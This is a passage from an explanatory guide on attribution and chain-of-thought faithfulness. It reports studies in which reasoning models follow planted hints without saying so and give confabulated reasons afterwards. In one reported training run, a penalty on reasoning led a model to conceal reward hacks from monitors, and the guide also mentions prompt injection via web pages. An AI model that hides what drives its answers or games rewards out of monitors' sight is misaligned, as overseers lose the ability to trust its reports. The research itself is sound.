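| Method | Extra runs per answer | What it needs | Main weakness |
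|---|---|---|---|
| Removing each passage in turn | One per passage | Answer probabilities, or repeated answers | Misses duplicated evidence |
| Exact Shapley values | Up to 2ⁿ for n passages | Answer probabilities | Too slow for many passages |
| ContextCite | 32 or more | Answer probabilities | Poor fit when many sources repeat a fact |
| AT2 | Less than one, after about 64,000 for training | Attention weights | Needs new training for each model |
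| OmniTrace | None | Attention weights | Accuracy varies between models |
| Changing the fact | One new answer per fact | Control over the passages | Shows only which source wins a conflict |

With five passages, the exact Shapley calculation takes at most 32 runs, no more than ContextCite. A developer might as well use the exact version and look at all the combinations, which would also reveal any duplicated evidence.

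### When support is enough

A reader who can check a claim fully against a source they trust doesn't need a faithful citation.

Checking is harder when the documents are long or technical. Wallat and colleagues give the examples of legal research and medical questions, where confirming that a source supports an answer can require a detailed understanding of the documents. Someone without that understanding may trust an answer because it appears to come from an authoritative source, and that trust is misplaced if the assistant added the source afterwards. A model that looks for a passage to match its answer may also pass over one that contradicts it. To notice this, the reader would have to check the other retrieved passages as well as the cited one.

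Faithfulness also matters to people who maintain an assistant. A company that updates its refund policy needs the assistant to follow the new document instead of repeating a rule it learned in training. The company can check this directly by changing a figure in a test copy of the policy and asking again, which shows whether the assistant follows the document or its training when the two conflict.

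When an answer is wrong, ablation can point a developer to the sentence the model misread. It can also expose hidden instructions planted in a web page to control the answer. In Cohen-Wang and colleagues' tests, ContextCite ranked such instructions as the most influential source more than 95% of the time.

A search company that wants to pay publishers for their contributions has a similar need. *MaxShapley* (2025) proposes dividing the credit using Shapley values, but it avoids repeated ablations by using a language model to score how well each source supports the answer's key points. However, a publisher could earn credit for a page that supports the answer even if the assistant never used it.

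## Reading a chain of thought as an explanation

The assistant's written comparison of the two opening years could help explain its answer, because a language model computes each new token from all the tokens before it, including its own written reasoning. Its fixed number of layers limits how much it can calculate before producing the next token, but it can get around this limit by writing down an intermediate result and then using it. *Measuring Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Faithfulness and Verbosity* (Meek, Sprejer and colleagues, 2025) therefore argues that any long, serial reasoning must pass through the text. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) notes that prompting a model to think out loud puts more of the relevant computation into words.

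However, the model can also draw directly on the question, the passages and what it learned in training when it answers. If it could have named the older structure without any reasoning, the written comparison may have contributed nothing.

Even when a model relies on a step, the step doesn't show how the model produced it. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Claude 3.5 Haiku adding 36 and 59. Researchers who traced the model's internal computation found that it combined a rough sum, "something near 36" plus "something near 60", with other addition features. When they asked how it got the answer, the model described the school method of carrying the one.

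### Mentioned, used and complete

People who treat a chain of thought as an explanation often assume three things at once, and each needs different evidence.

| Claim | How to test it | Result that counts against it |
|---|---|---|
| The text mentions what mattered | Add a cue that changes the answer, then read the text | The answer follows the cue, but the text never refers to it |
| The model used the text | Cut, change or insert text | The answer stays the same |
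| The text is complete | No test can confirm this | Any influence that the text leaves out |

Suppose the model tends to choose whichever structure the first passage describes, which here is the bridge. Even if the chain of thought mentioned both years and the model used them, the explanation would be incomplete because it would leave out the order of the passages. Swapping passages 1 and 2 would test for this tendency but would not reveal others.

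### Hint tests

In a hint test, researchers ask a model the same question with and without a cue that points to one of the answers. If the model switches to that answer, they check whether its reasoning mentions the cue. Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced the approach in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). In one version, they gave the model example questions in which the correct option was always in the same position. As Barez and colleagues recount, GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often picked that position for a new question, but their reasoning never mentioned the pattern. When the pattern pointed to wrong answers, accuracy fell by as much as 36%, and the models justified those answers in detail.

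The online essay *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* describes Turpin and colleagues' experiment as a test of a simple causal diagram in which the question affects the answer only through the chain of thought. The results rule out that diagram, because the cue affected the answer without appearing in the chain of thought. But the chain of thought may also have affected the answer.

#### Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1

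In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran hint tests on two reasoning models, which developers train to write a long chain of thought before answering. They used multiple-choice questions and six types of hint, including a remark that a Stanford professor favoured an option and fake metadata containing the answer.

Only answers that a hint changed count towards the score. Suppose a model answers 100 four-option questions. With a hint, it switches to the hinted option on 30 of them, and its reasoning mentions the hint in 12 of those cases, a rate of 40%. But some of the switches may be due to chance. If the model also switches to each of the two other available options 4 times, then about 4 of the 30 switches probably had nothing to do with the hint. Removing them gives a corrected rate of 12 / 26, or 46%. Chen and colleagues made a correction of this kind.

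On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned a hint in 25% of the cases where it had used one, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. For a group of more worrying hints, such as one that began "you have gained unauthorized access to the system", the rates were 41% for Claude and 19% for R1. The chains of thought that left out the hint were substantially longer on average than the ones that mentioned it, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions.

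Anthropic also trained Claude on difficult mathematics and coding problems, expecting it to mention hints more often if it relied more on its written reasoning. The rate rose at first but levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on the other. In another experiment, Anthropic rewarded models during training for choosing wrong answers that a hint pointed to. They learned to follow the hint in more than 99% of cases, but in most test settings they mentioned it less than 2% of the time.

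#### Twelve open models and two ways of scoring

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) used the same six types of hint on 12 reasoning models with publicly available weights. Each model answered 498 questions, once without a hint and once with each type, for a total of 41,832 runs. In 10,276 of them, the model changed its answer to the hinted one. Young then scored the reasoning twice, once using Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge and once using a keyword search, with a panel of three models judging only the unclear cases.

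| Model | Mentions the hint, according to keywords and the panel | According to Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 97.6% | 89.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 94.7% | 84.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 94.8% | 74.8% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 98.9% | 68.3% |
| QwQ-32B | 66.5% | 56.3% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 37.1% | 39.7% |
| All 12 models | 82.6% | 69.7% |

The overall rates are 12.9 percentage points apart, and the gap is much wider for some models. Qwen3.5-27B ranks seventh of the 12 by one method and first by the other. The main difference is that a keyword search accepts any reference to the professor, while the Claude judge had to decide whether the reasoning depended on the professor's view. If a model writes "the professor suggests B, but I'll work it out myself" and then answers B, the two methods may well disagree. For hints based on an expert's opinion, the rate was 97.3% with keywords and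 the panel, and 53.9% with Claude.

The panel's three judges also saw only the first 4,000 characters of the reasoning, or roughly 1,000 tokens. The median chain of thought from one model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, had 3,818 tokens, so the judges could have missed some mentions later in the reasoning.

Model size explained almost none of the variation, but the type of hint mattered a lot. As scored by the Claude judge, models mentioned the hint 79.4% of the time when it was presented as an answer key obtained without authorisation, but only 35.5% of the time when it was presented as their own earlier answer.

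The 74.8% figure for R1 is almost twice Anthropic's 39%. Young suggests that the newer study worded its hints more explicitly, that the hosted version of R1 may have changed, and that the Claude judge used a broader definition of a mention.

#### Newer models

A 2026 replication on 30 models, *Hint based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work on…*, found more evidence that the judge matters. It could not reproduce the R1 results. With Claude Opus 4.8 as the judge, R1 appeared to mention hints far more often than in the original study. With Claude 3 Opus, which dates from around the time of that study, the rate came close to the published one. There are no correct labels to show which judge is right, so 25% and 39% can't be treated as fixed properties of a model.

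The replication found that several later Claude models still follow hints, although less often when the hint is wrong. Anthropic's documentation for these models had stated that hint tests no longer worked well because the models rarely followed hints. Claude Fable 5 followed wrong hints more often than any other Claude model in the test. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models also had some of the highest rates, yet they rarely mentioned the hints they followed. For these newer closed models, the judge saw only a summary of the reasoning, so their scores are not comparable with those of models that show the full text.

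All 30 models mentioned wrong hints more often than right ones, by a median of 34 percentage points. Part of this gap comes from the scoring. A model given a correct hint can often produce a valid argument for the same answer, which makes it hard for the judge to decide whether the hint was needed. When the judge counted any mention, the median gap was still about 21 points. Young cites a similar result from Cornish and Rogers, who gave R1 445 logic puzzles and found that it acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time and helpful ones less than 2% of the time. Omissions may therefore be most likely when the answer is correct and the reasoning is convincing.

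### Cutting the reasoning short

Hint tests examine what the text mentions, but researchers have to change the text to find out whether the model used it. Tamera Lanham and colleagues did this with Claude models in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), cutting the reasoning short, adding mistakes and rewording it. According to Young, they found that the reasoning's effect on the answer varied substantially from task to task.

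Here is how a truncation test could work for the assistant. Besides the question about which structure opened first, suppose the user asks how many days passed between 24 May 1883, when the bridge opened, and 31 March 1889, when the tower was inaugurated. The chain of thought has three steps:

1. From 24 May 1883 to 24 May 1888 is five years with two leap days, or 1,827 days.
2. From 24 May 1888 to 31 March 1889 is 311 days.
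3. The total is 1,827 + 311 = 2,138 days.

The reasoning about whether the bridge or the tower opened first also has three steps: the bridge's year, the tower's year and the comparison. A developer cuts each chain after every step and has the model answer immediately, 50 times per cut. The table uses made-up but realistic numbers to show how often the model gives its original answer.

| Reasoning kept | Which opened first? | How many days? |
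|---|---|---|
| None | 48 of 50 (96%) | 1 of 50 (2%) |
| Step 1 | 49 of 50 (98%) | 3 of 50 (6%) |
| Steps 1 and 2 | 50 of 50 (100%) | 45 of 50 (90%) |
| All three | 50 of 50 (100%) | 50 of 50 (100%) |

The model would almost always give the same answer about which structure opened first without writing any reasoning, so the text is weak evidence of how it reached that answer. The reasoning may still be accurate, since the model may compare the two years internally in much the way it describes.

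The model does need the text to count the days. Most of the increase comes at step 2, once both parts of the sum are available. To check whether the model uses the numbers themselves, the developer can then change 1,827 to 1,872 and let it continue. If it answers 2,183, it used the altered number. If it still answers 2,138, it either noticed the mistake or worked out the number again.

### When models follow a planted mistake

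In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) ran this second kind of test on a large scale. They took questions that a model had answered correctly, put an error in one step of its reasoning, deleted everything after that step, and made the model continue. The table shows how often Gemma-2-9B-IT, a 9-billion-parameter model, followed the error to a wrong answer.

| Questions | Normal accuracy | Followed the error |
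|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 86.5% | 3.9% |
| MMLU (academic subjects) | 74.8% | 22.3% |
| BIG-Bench Hard (difficult reasoning) | 57.9% | 40.9% |

The harder the questions were for the model, the more often a mistake in the text changed the answer. But Jia and Mu had used altered numbers and operators on GSM8K and misleading statements on the other two benchmarks, so the type of error could have caused the difference. To check, they tried misleading statements on GSM8K, and the model followed 6.5% of them. It followed 64.5% of the altered numbers in a harder set of arithmetic problems. Difficulty therefore mattered much more than the type of error. Within MMLU, where all questions have the same format, the rate ranged from 7.5% for high-school psychology to 53.7% for "global facts".

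The rate for BIG-Bench Hard is probably too high. Human annotators checked a random sample and found that the model had followed the error in 24% of the BIG-Bench Hard cases, compared with 44% according to the study's own labels. The order of the three benchmarks stayed the same, with 15% for MMLU and none for GSM8K.

The pattern was similar in a Llama model but weaker in a small model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, which followed 16.8% of the errors on BIG-Bench Hard. Jia and Mu suggest that training in reasoning made the distilled model more likely to check its own work.

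When a model follows an error inserted into its chain of thought, it has clearly used the text. Recovery is harder to interpret, because the model still has the question and the earlier steps and can redo the damaged step, possibly by writing out the calculation again. Jia and Mu call the reasoning on easy tasks "decorative", but their test shows only that no single damaged step was essential.

### Inserting a thought

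In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked three models for lists such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century, for which the models almost always included Einstein. They then inserted a sentence at the start of the model's reasoning telling it to leave Einstein out. In one version, the stated reason was hatred of humans, and in the other, it was that pseudo-scientific groups had co-opted Einstein's name. Afterwards, they asked the model why Einstein was missing.

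| | DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen3-235B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed the expected item, nothing inserted | 99.7% | 99.8% | 99.6% |
| Listed it after the hateful reason | 26.4% | 8.1% | 7.8% |
| Listed it after the plausible reason | 43.6% | 7.1% | 13.9% |
| Gave the hateful reason when asked | 5.1% | 17.9% | 1.0% |
| Gave the plausible reason when asked | 35.3% | 70.9% | 14.2% |

The models' answers depend on text in their reasoning. But the inserted sentence was a direct instruction, unlike most reasoning steps, so the models' own reasoning may have less influence on their answers.

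The last two rows concern explanations the model gave afterwards. Anyone reading the chain of thought would have seen the inserted sentence, but someone who only asked the model later would usually have got a different reason, such as a wish to cover a range of fields. Some of R1's rates may be too low. Hao and colleagues report as many follow-up questions as inserted thoughts, which suggests that they asked why Einstein was missing even when R1 had listed him. If we count only the lists without the expected item, R1's 35.3% could rise to as much as 63%, but its 5.1% only to about 7%.

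*Reasoning Models Confabulate to Defend Injected Beliefs About Their Own Requests* (2026) asked six reasoning models for a haiku on one topic and, without changing the text, edited their internal state to represent another, such as blockchain. When the models then had to quote the request, the edit changed what all six reported. A chain of thought can therefore be wrong even about what the user asked.

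### Reasoning that continues after the answer is settled

In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried to detect when a model settles on its answer. They used the logit lens, which shows the tokens a model would favour if an intermediate layer were its last. They counted the model as committed once the correct answer had a probability above 30%. After each reasoning step, they compared whether the model had committed with whether its text had stated the answer.

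Across nine models and seven sets of questions, the internal signal and the text agreed on 61.9% of steps. In 58.0% of the detected mismatches, the signal had already stabilised while the model kept writing. On one graduate-level science question, Qwen3.5-9B had settled on an answer by the second step but kept writing about alternatives. Replacing the text of such steps changed accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points, so most of that text was probably not needed for the answer.

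A probability of 30% is a low threshold for calling an answer settled, although the agreement rate changed little when Li and colleagues used thresholds from 10% to 50%. Some of the later text may also be a real check that confirmed the answer. Still, a reader who assumes the model was undecided until its last paragraph will often be wrong.

### Picking out the steps that matter

Even when a model uses its reasoning, a reader may not be able to tell which parts it used. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (Du, Hoyle and colleagues, 2026) measures the importance of each step by letting the model continue 50 times from just before the step and 50 times from just after it. A step is important if it changes how often the model reaches its original answer. Unlike the truncation test above, which makes the model answer at once, this test lets it finish its reasoning.

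In one geometry problem, the model wrote twice that it might have made an error, and the two sentences look equally important on the page. The first said the error might be in the problem setup and that it should check again, which made no difference. Later, it wrote that the error might be in the coordinates of point A. That step uncovered a sign error in where it had placed the point and raised the probability of its final answer from about 52% to about 94%.

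Only 1.8% of steps in the main test were important. Du and colleagues asked other language models, not people, to identify these steps from the text. The models did better than chance but fell far below the best score possible given the measurements. Extra training helped, mostly on responses that ended in a wrong answer. Among the 0.5% of steps the trained models rated highest, 55–60% of those in wrong responses were important, compared with only 8–16% of those in correct responses. People might do better, but the geometry example suggests that they would also struggle.

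Du and colleagues used the same measure in a hint test. They gave a small Qwen model 100 moral dilemmas, with and without a cue suggesting that the person describing the situation was not in the wrong. The share of responses with at least one important step was 58% without the cue and only 15% with it. The cue had mostly settled the answer before the reasoning began, so even a sentence mentioning the cue might have had no effect.

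A logically necessary step can still score zero on this measure. If the model would calculate the same subtotal every time, writing it down doesn't change the expected answer, even though the answer may depend on that subtotal.

### Is a chain of thought an explanation?

Barez and colleagues argue that a chain of thought is neither necessary nor sufficient for trustworthy interpretability. In their account, a faithful chain must contain sound reasoning that the conclusion depends on and disclose all the relevant causes, but it doesn't have to match the internal computation piece by piece. Their evidence includes the hint tests and cases of silent correction. In one such case, a model calculates the longest side of a triangle as 16, then uses the correct value, 13, in the next step without comment, so anyone who followed the written steps would get a different answer from the model's.

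"Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability" warns most strongly about people relying on chains of thought in medicine, law and self-driving cars. It estimates that 244 of 1,000 recent papers using chains of thought treated them as a way to interpret the model. It recommends keeping chains of thought for communication but checking them with causal tests before treating them as explanations.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reached a more optimistic conclusion in August 2025. Its *June August 2025 progress report* describes a study that gave models clues to questions they could not otherwise answer. When a model needed its chain of thought to use a clue, the text almost always contained enough information for an automated monitor to detect that the model was using one.

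This fits a common objection to the Anthropic study. A commenter in the online discussion *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* pointed out that a model can take in "the answer is C" without writing anything, so the study doesn't show that a model could hide a long and difficult plan. Anthropic acknowledged that its tasks were not hard enough to require a chain of thought.

Anthropic found that models mentioned hints less often on harder questions, which is compatible with METR's result because the two studies varied different kinds of difficulty. METR made the clue harder to use, while Anthropic paired harder questions with the same simple hints. A hard question gives the model more reason to take a simple hint, and the model can still use it without writing out any work.

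Jia and Mu's results support METR's explanation, because models depended more on the text when the task was difficult for them. Li and colleagues' results complicate it, because the timing of the chain of thought tended to match the internal signal least on the tasks where the chain of thought improved accuracy most. A chain of thought can therefore contain work that the model needed and still be a poor guide to when the model reached its answer.

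METR's finding also has limits. *LLM CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires…*, a post about a similar experiment, notes that a model may ignore a complex clue because it can't decode the clue or is less inclined to use it. The experiment couldn't distinguish between these explanations, so it doesn't show that models tend to reason openly.

Much of the dispute comes from the two sides having different uses in mind. A monitor looking for cheating only needs the text to contain a sign of it. An explanation of one answer has to identify what produced that answer, and a single omitted cue can make it wrong. The model can answer the question about which structure opened first without reasoning, so the warning from Barez and colleagues applies. It depends on the written numbers to count the days, so those numbers are the first place to look for the source of a wrong total.

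### What happens when training penalises the text

Training can also change what a chain of thought reveals. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* notes that when an ordinary model reasons only because it was prompted to, its reasoning is under the same pressure to look helpful and harmless as the rest of its output. Training on the reasoning text puts similar pressure on reasoning models.

In October 2026, Google reported what happened when this occurred by accident. A penalty for reward hacking, which means taking shortcuts that earn a high score without doing the task properly, had also been affecting a model's written reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) analyses a small training run of this kind, which was not part of any production model. Over the course of training:

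- Terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning.
- Features of the solutions that are associated with hacking became 26% more common.
- The share of hacks that the reasoning didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

Suppose there were 100 hacks at the beginning, and that the 26% increase reflects the number of hacks. About 11 of the first 100 would have gone unmentioned, compared with about 46 of 126 at the end. Openly discussed hacks would have fallen only from 89 to 80. Someone who just counted hacking-related words would have thought the problem had shrunk by more than half, even though the number of hacks had grown.

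In a comparable run without the penalty on its reasoning, the model discussed hacks about as often at the end as at the beginning. This is evidence that the penalty caused the change, although the comparison is between two small runs.

Some models can adjust their reasoning text on request. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro scored higher than any other current model on CoTControl, a benchmark of how well models control what they write in their chain of thought. When a model with a high score doesn't mention a factor, the omission is weaker evidence that the factor played no part in its answer, though the score doesn't show that the model leaves things out in ordinary use.

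## Reading a summary of hidden reasoning

A researcher needs the full text of a chain of thought to cut it short or insert a mistake. Users of the main commercial models get at most a summary, so they have to judge a shortened account of a chain of thought that may itself be incomplete.

### What the providers show

The table compares three developer guides: OpenAI's guide to its reasoning models, Anthropic's *Thinking* and Google's *Gemini thinking*. OpenAI's guide describes GPT-5.5, Anthropic's covers its current models, including Claude Fable 5.2, and Google's describes the Gemini 2.5 and 3 series.

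| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | Answer only | Answer only on newer models, with a summary on Claude Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and earlier | Answer only |
| Options | A concise or detailed summary, depending on the model | A summary, progress notes only, or neither | A summary or none |
| Who writes the summary | A "summarizer" that the guide doesn't identify | A different model from the one that reasoned | The reasoning model, after its full reasoning |
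| Full reasoning | Hidden, or encrypted on request | Encrypted | Encrypted |

Some developers must verify their organisation with OpenAI before they can get summaries from its latest models. Even with summaries switched on, Google's models can omit the summary when a simple request needed little reasoning, and Anthropic sometimes withholds part of the reasoning for safety and returns an encrypted block in its place.

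Several Claude models also write progress notes for the user between steps of a long task. When summaries are on, a reader can't tell these notes from summarised reasoning.

The companies give different reasons for hiding the full text. OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API* cites safety and Anthropic's guide cites preventing misuse, both without detail. Google's explanation was mostly about its product. In 2025, developers complained in a forum thread, *Massive Regression*, that the full reasoning had disappeared from AI Studio, Google's web tool for developers. One reply argued that summaries made a better product in the Gemini app because very few people read the reasoning there. VentureBeat's *Google's Gemini transparency cut leaves enterprise developers debugging blind* attributes this explanation to Logan Kilpatrick, a senior product manager at Google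 DeepMind.

The same reply accepted that developers had good reasons to want the full text. Another reply from Google conceded that the summaries lacked the depth people needed to debug prompts and check the model's assumptions. Google still advises developers to read the summary when they get an unexpected response, so they can find out how the model reached its conclusion.

### Three places to lose information

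Information can be lost when the model's computation is turned into a written chain of thought, when that chain of thought is summarized, and when the user reads only the answer.

Suppose the user asks how many days passed between the opening of the bridge and the opening of the tower, and adds that a friend got 2,183. The right number depends on which date counts as the tower's opening. It is 2,138 if the tower opened at its inauguration on 31 March 1889, and 2,183 if it opened on 15 May, when the public could first enter.

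| Stage | What happens | Friend's influence |
|---|---|---|
| Computation | The friend's figure tips the model towards 15 May | Decisive |
| Chain of thought | The model counts 2,138 days from 24 May 1883 to 31 March 1889, notes that the friend's 2,183 is 45 higher, and switches to 15 May 1889 because it fits | Visible |
| Summary | "Counted 2,183 days from 24 May 1883 to 15 May 1889" | Gone |
| Answer | 2,183 days | Gone |

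The model picked 15 May because that date agreed with the friend, and it would have answered 2,138 if the friend had never come up. The summary is true and its arithmetic is correct, but a reader will probably assume that the model had a historical reason for preferring 15 May.

The model doesn't write its answer from the summary. Anthropic's reasoning model never receives the summary, and the Google forum reply describes summaries as "purely cosmetic", with no effect on the model's performance. Planting a mistake in a summary would therefore test nothing, because it could not affect the answer.

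The first loss may be especially large for an assistant that retrieves documents. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies…*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) gave 15 open models information about a user's preferences, such as a political leaning, placing the same text either in the user's message or in a tool's output. When an answer followed the preference, they checked whether the chain of thought recorded a decision to tailor the answer.

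All 15 models recorded that decision less often when the information came from a tool. The gap ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. The exact rates depended on which model judged the reasoning, but a second judge reproduced the main findings. Search results often reach an assistant as tool output, so even a perfect summary of its reasoning might not reveal how a retrieved passage influenced the answer.

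### How much the answer leaves out

When a model shows both its full reasoning and its answer, researchers can compare the two. For *Lie to Me*, the study of hints in 12 open models, Young searched both texts for words related to the hint. These words appeared in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the answers.

In a companion paper, *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) took 10,506 cases in which one of these models had followed a misleading hint and sorted them by where the hint-related words appeared.

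| | In the answer | Not in the answer |
|---|---|---|
| **In the reasoning** | 32.4% | 55.4% |
| **Not in the reasoning** | 0.5% | 11.8% |

Someone who read only the answers would have found a mention in about a third of cases. Someone who also read the reasoning would have found one in 88%, and the remaining 11.8% had no mention in either.

The share of cases with a mention of the hint only in the reasoning ranged from 19.6% for Qwen3.5-27B to 94.7% for Step-3.5-Flash. It was 93.0% for GPT-OSS-120B, and none of that model's 819 answers contained a hint-related word. The type of hint also mattered. A mention appeared in both the reasoning and the answer in 58.8% of cases where a professor had supposedly recommended an option, but only in the reasoning in 62.7% of cases where the hint was an answer key obtained without authorisation.

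The keyword search may exaggerate the gap. Some of the keywords, such as "source" and "evaluation", are ordinary words that can appear without referring to a hint. A chain of thought of several thousand tokens is much more likely than a short answer to contain one by chance. As Young points out, the search can also miss paraphrases in either text. It isn't clear which way that would shift the result.

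These figures describe answers, so they are only indirect evidence about summaries. A summary is supposed to describe the reasoning and could well keep more of the mentions than an answer, which people expect to give a conclusion. The figures are more directly relevant to the default settings of the commercial models, since many users see only the answer.

### Comparing summaries with the full reasoning

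Direct evidence is scarce, but Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues (2026) report that the full reasoning of commercial models was more detailed than the summaries supplied with it. Any summary leaves out detail, so this doesn't show whether the missing detail mattered.

For an open model, anyone can generate summaries and measure what they lose. *Self-Improving Long-Horizon Reasoning by Learning Summaries from Local Continuations* (2026) studies summaries that a model uses to continue a long task, but two of its measures would work just as well here:

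- Source-item recall is the share of items in the reasoning, such as recorded values, that the summary keeps.
- The bad-item rate covers items in the summary that are absent from the reasoning or contradict it.

The chain of thought about the tower contains six dates and numbers: 24 May 1883, 31 March 1889, 15 May 1889, 2,138, 2,183 and 45. The summary keeps three of them, so its recall is 50%, and it has no bad items. Neither score reflects that the summary left out the reason for the answer. The number 2,183 counts toward recall even though the summary no longer connects it with the friend.

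How much the information lost in a summary matters depends on what the summary is used for. *Higher Reasoning Effort Improves Reference Verifiability and Changes Reasoning Summaries in GPT-5.5* (Mobini, Algaba and Ginis, 2026) describes an earlier comparison that used five open Qwen3 and gpt-oss models and aimed to rank answers by how likely they were to be correct. Summaries provided most of the information that the full reasoning did when the original prompt was left out, but added little when it was included. Summaries may therefore help sort good answers from bad ones, but the comparison didn't test whether they preserve the cause of an answer.

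Summaries can also make reasoning easier to follow. *ReTrace* (2025) tested a tool that organises a chain of thought visually and summarises it at several levels. In a study with 18 participants, people using the tool described the model's strategy better and found the work less demanding than people reading the raw text. The tool let readers open up more detail when they wanted it. The commercial summaries don't, so readers can't compare even a clear summary with the original.

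### Studies that score summaries

A hint test based on summaries measures the model and the summariser together. Suppose a model follows a hint 100 times and its reasoning mentions the hint in 60 of those cases. If the summariser keeps 42 of the mentions, researchers will report a rate of 42%. They would report the same rate if the reasoning had mentioned the hint every time and the summariser had dropped 58 mentions. If the summariser never adds a mention, the true rate could be anywhere from 42% to 100%.

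Summaries also make it hard to compare models over time. According to Anthropic's older guide *Extended thinking*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full reasoning, while the Claude 4 models returned summaries. The finding that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned hints 25% of the time therefore can't be compared with a rate measured from a later Claude model's summaries.

Two models may not be comparable even if both have their reasoning summarised. On Claude Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and earlier models, the first few lines of the summary are more detailed than the rest, so a hint that the model mentions straight away is probably more likely to appear in the summary than one it mentions later.

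Mobini and colleagues had similar difficulties with GPT-5.5. They asked it to suggest 20 references for each of 1,000 papers, once with low reasoning effort and once with high. Another run of GPT-5.5 scored the summaries of its reasoning for four behaviours, including caution about uncertain references and checks of details such as authors and titles.

All four behaviours scored higher at high effort, but the median summary also grew from 74 to 248 words, and a longer summary has more room to mention a check. Among high-effort summaries, the share that described checking details rose from 34% at 51–100 tokens to 94% above 600 tokens. Mobini and colleagues therefore could not separate the effect of effort from that of length. They also warn that the summaries don't capture the model's full reasoning.

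The paper gave the lowest score to runs with no summary, which were 138 of the low-effort runs and 101 of the high-effort ones, but noted that a missing summary didn't establish that the model had skipped the checks. Including or excluding such runs can noticeably change a result. If 40 of 100 runs have a summary that mentions a check and 14 have no summary, the rate is 40% with those 14 included and 47% without them.

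### What a reader can still check

A summary may contain calculations, facts and sources that a reader can verify without knowing anything about the model. Anthropic's guide gives an example in which the model finds the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462. The summary sets out three divisions:

- 1071 = 2 × 462 + 147
- 462 = 3 × 147 + 21
- 147 = 7 × 21 + 0

The last non-zero remainder, 21, is the answer. Anyone can redo these steps, and they prove the result even if the model found it some other way. Similarly, if a summary of the assistant's reasoning gives 1889 as the tower's opening year and cites passage 2, the reader can check the year in that passage.

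Statements about what the model did are harder to verify. In Mobini and colleagues' study, GPT-5.5 had no search tools, so when a summary described checking whether a reference existed, the model could only have checked from memory. At a given level of effort, references were not consistently more likely to be real when the summary described more checking. A reader should therefore look up the references, however careful the summary sounds. If a model does have tools, the developer can check the record of tool calls for any search the summary mentions.

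Comparing the summary with the answer can also reveal errors. If the count in the summary ends at 15 May but the answer gives 31 March, that is a sign that something went wrong. Small differences are normal, though. In an example from OpenAI's guide, the summary mentions possibly adding a hint of Paris's charm to an answer about the capital of France, but the answer is just "The capital of France is Paris."

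Developers can estimate how much a summary condenses the reasoning, because OpenAI and Google report the number of reasoning tokens. If the model used 10,000 reasoning tokens and the summary has 200, the summary is about 2% as long as the reasoning. The ratio doesn't show whether anything important is missing, since much of a long chain of thought may be repetition.

In the tower example, the user could find the influence of the friend's figure by asking the question several times without mentioning the friend and seeing whether the assistant still chose 15 May. Even a careful reading of the summary would not reveal this influence.

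## Testing an explanation before relying on it

Asking the assistant the same question without mentioning the friend is one example of a general approach, which is to change something and check whether the output and the explanation respond as they should. A reviewer can run five such tests, starting with the easiest. Three of them, repeating the explanation, altering the input and removing parts of the input, only require the ability to run the model. The other two, randomising the model and planting a known cause, require changing or retraining it, so developers usually run them once per method rather than for every decision.

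### Repeating the explanation and changing the input slightly

The reviewer first runs the explanation method on the same output several times with different random seeds. If the main reasons change, as they sometimes do with SHAP and LIME, the bank should not send an applicant the reasons from a single run.

With a language model, the output may change too. Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik (2025) point out in *llmSHAP* that the Shapley value's guarantees assume the model always gives the same output for the same input, and language models often don't. The reviewer should therefore rerun the model to check whether its answer changes before rerunning the explanation. If the answer varies, one solution is to fix the wording of one answer and measure the probability the model assigns to it each time.

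The next test is to make a change that should make no difference, such as adding a dollar to the applicant's income. If the score stays at 30% but the reasons change, the explanation method is at fault. If the score jumps as well, a faithful explanation should change with it.

Written reasoning needs a different comparison, between the model's description of itself and its behaviour on related inputs. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that the two should be consistent. If the assistant gives a historical reason for choosing 15 May, it should choose that date with or without the friend's figure. Each answer can look coherent on its own, and the problem appears only when someone compares them, as Pres and colleagues note about models that agree too readily with users.

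### Removing the inputs said to matter

If an explanation ranks the inputs correctly, removing the top ones should change the output quickly. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, turned this idea into two scores for image classifiers:

- The deletion score is the area under a curve that shows the model's probability as inputs are removed, most important first. Lower is better.
- The insertion score is the area under the corresponding curve when inputs are added to an empty or blurred image, again most important first. Higher is better.

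Both scores range from 0 to 1. We can calculate them for the loan applicant by replacing each feature with the typical applicant's value. SHAP ranked missed payments first, debt second and income third.

| Features replaced | SHAP's order | Reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 30% |
| One | 22% | 27% |
| Two | 12% | 21% |
| All three | 10% | 10% |
| **Deletion score** | **0.18** | **0.23** |

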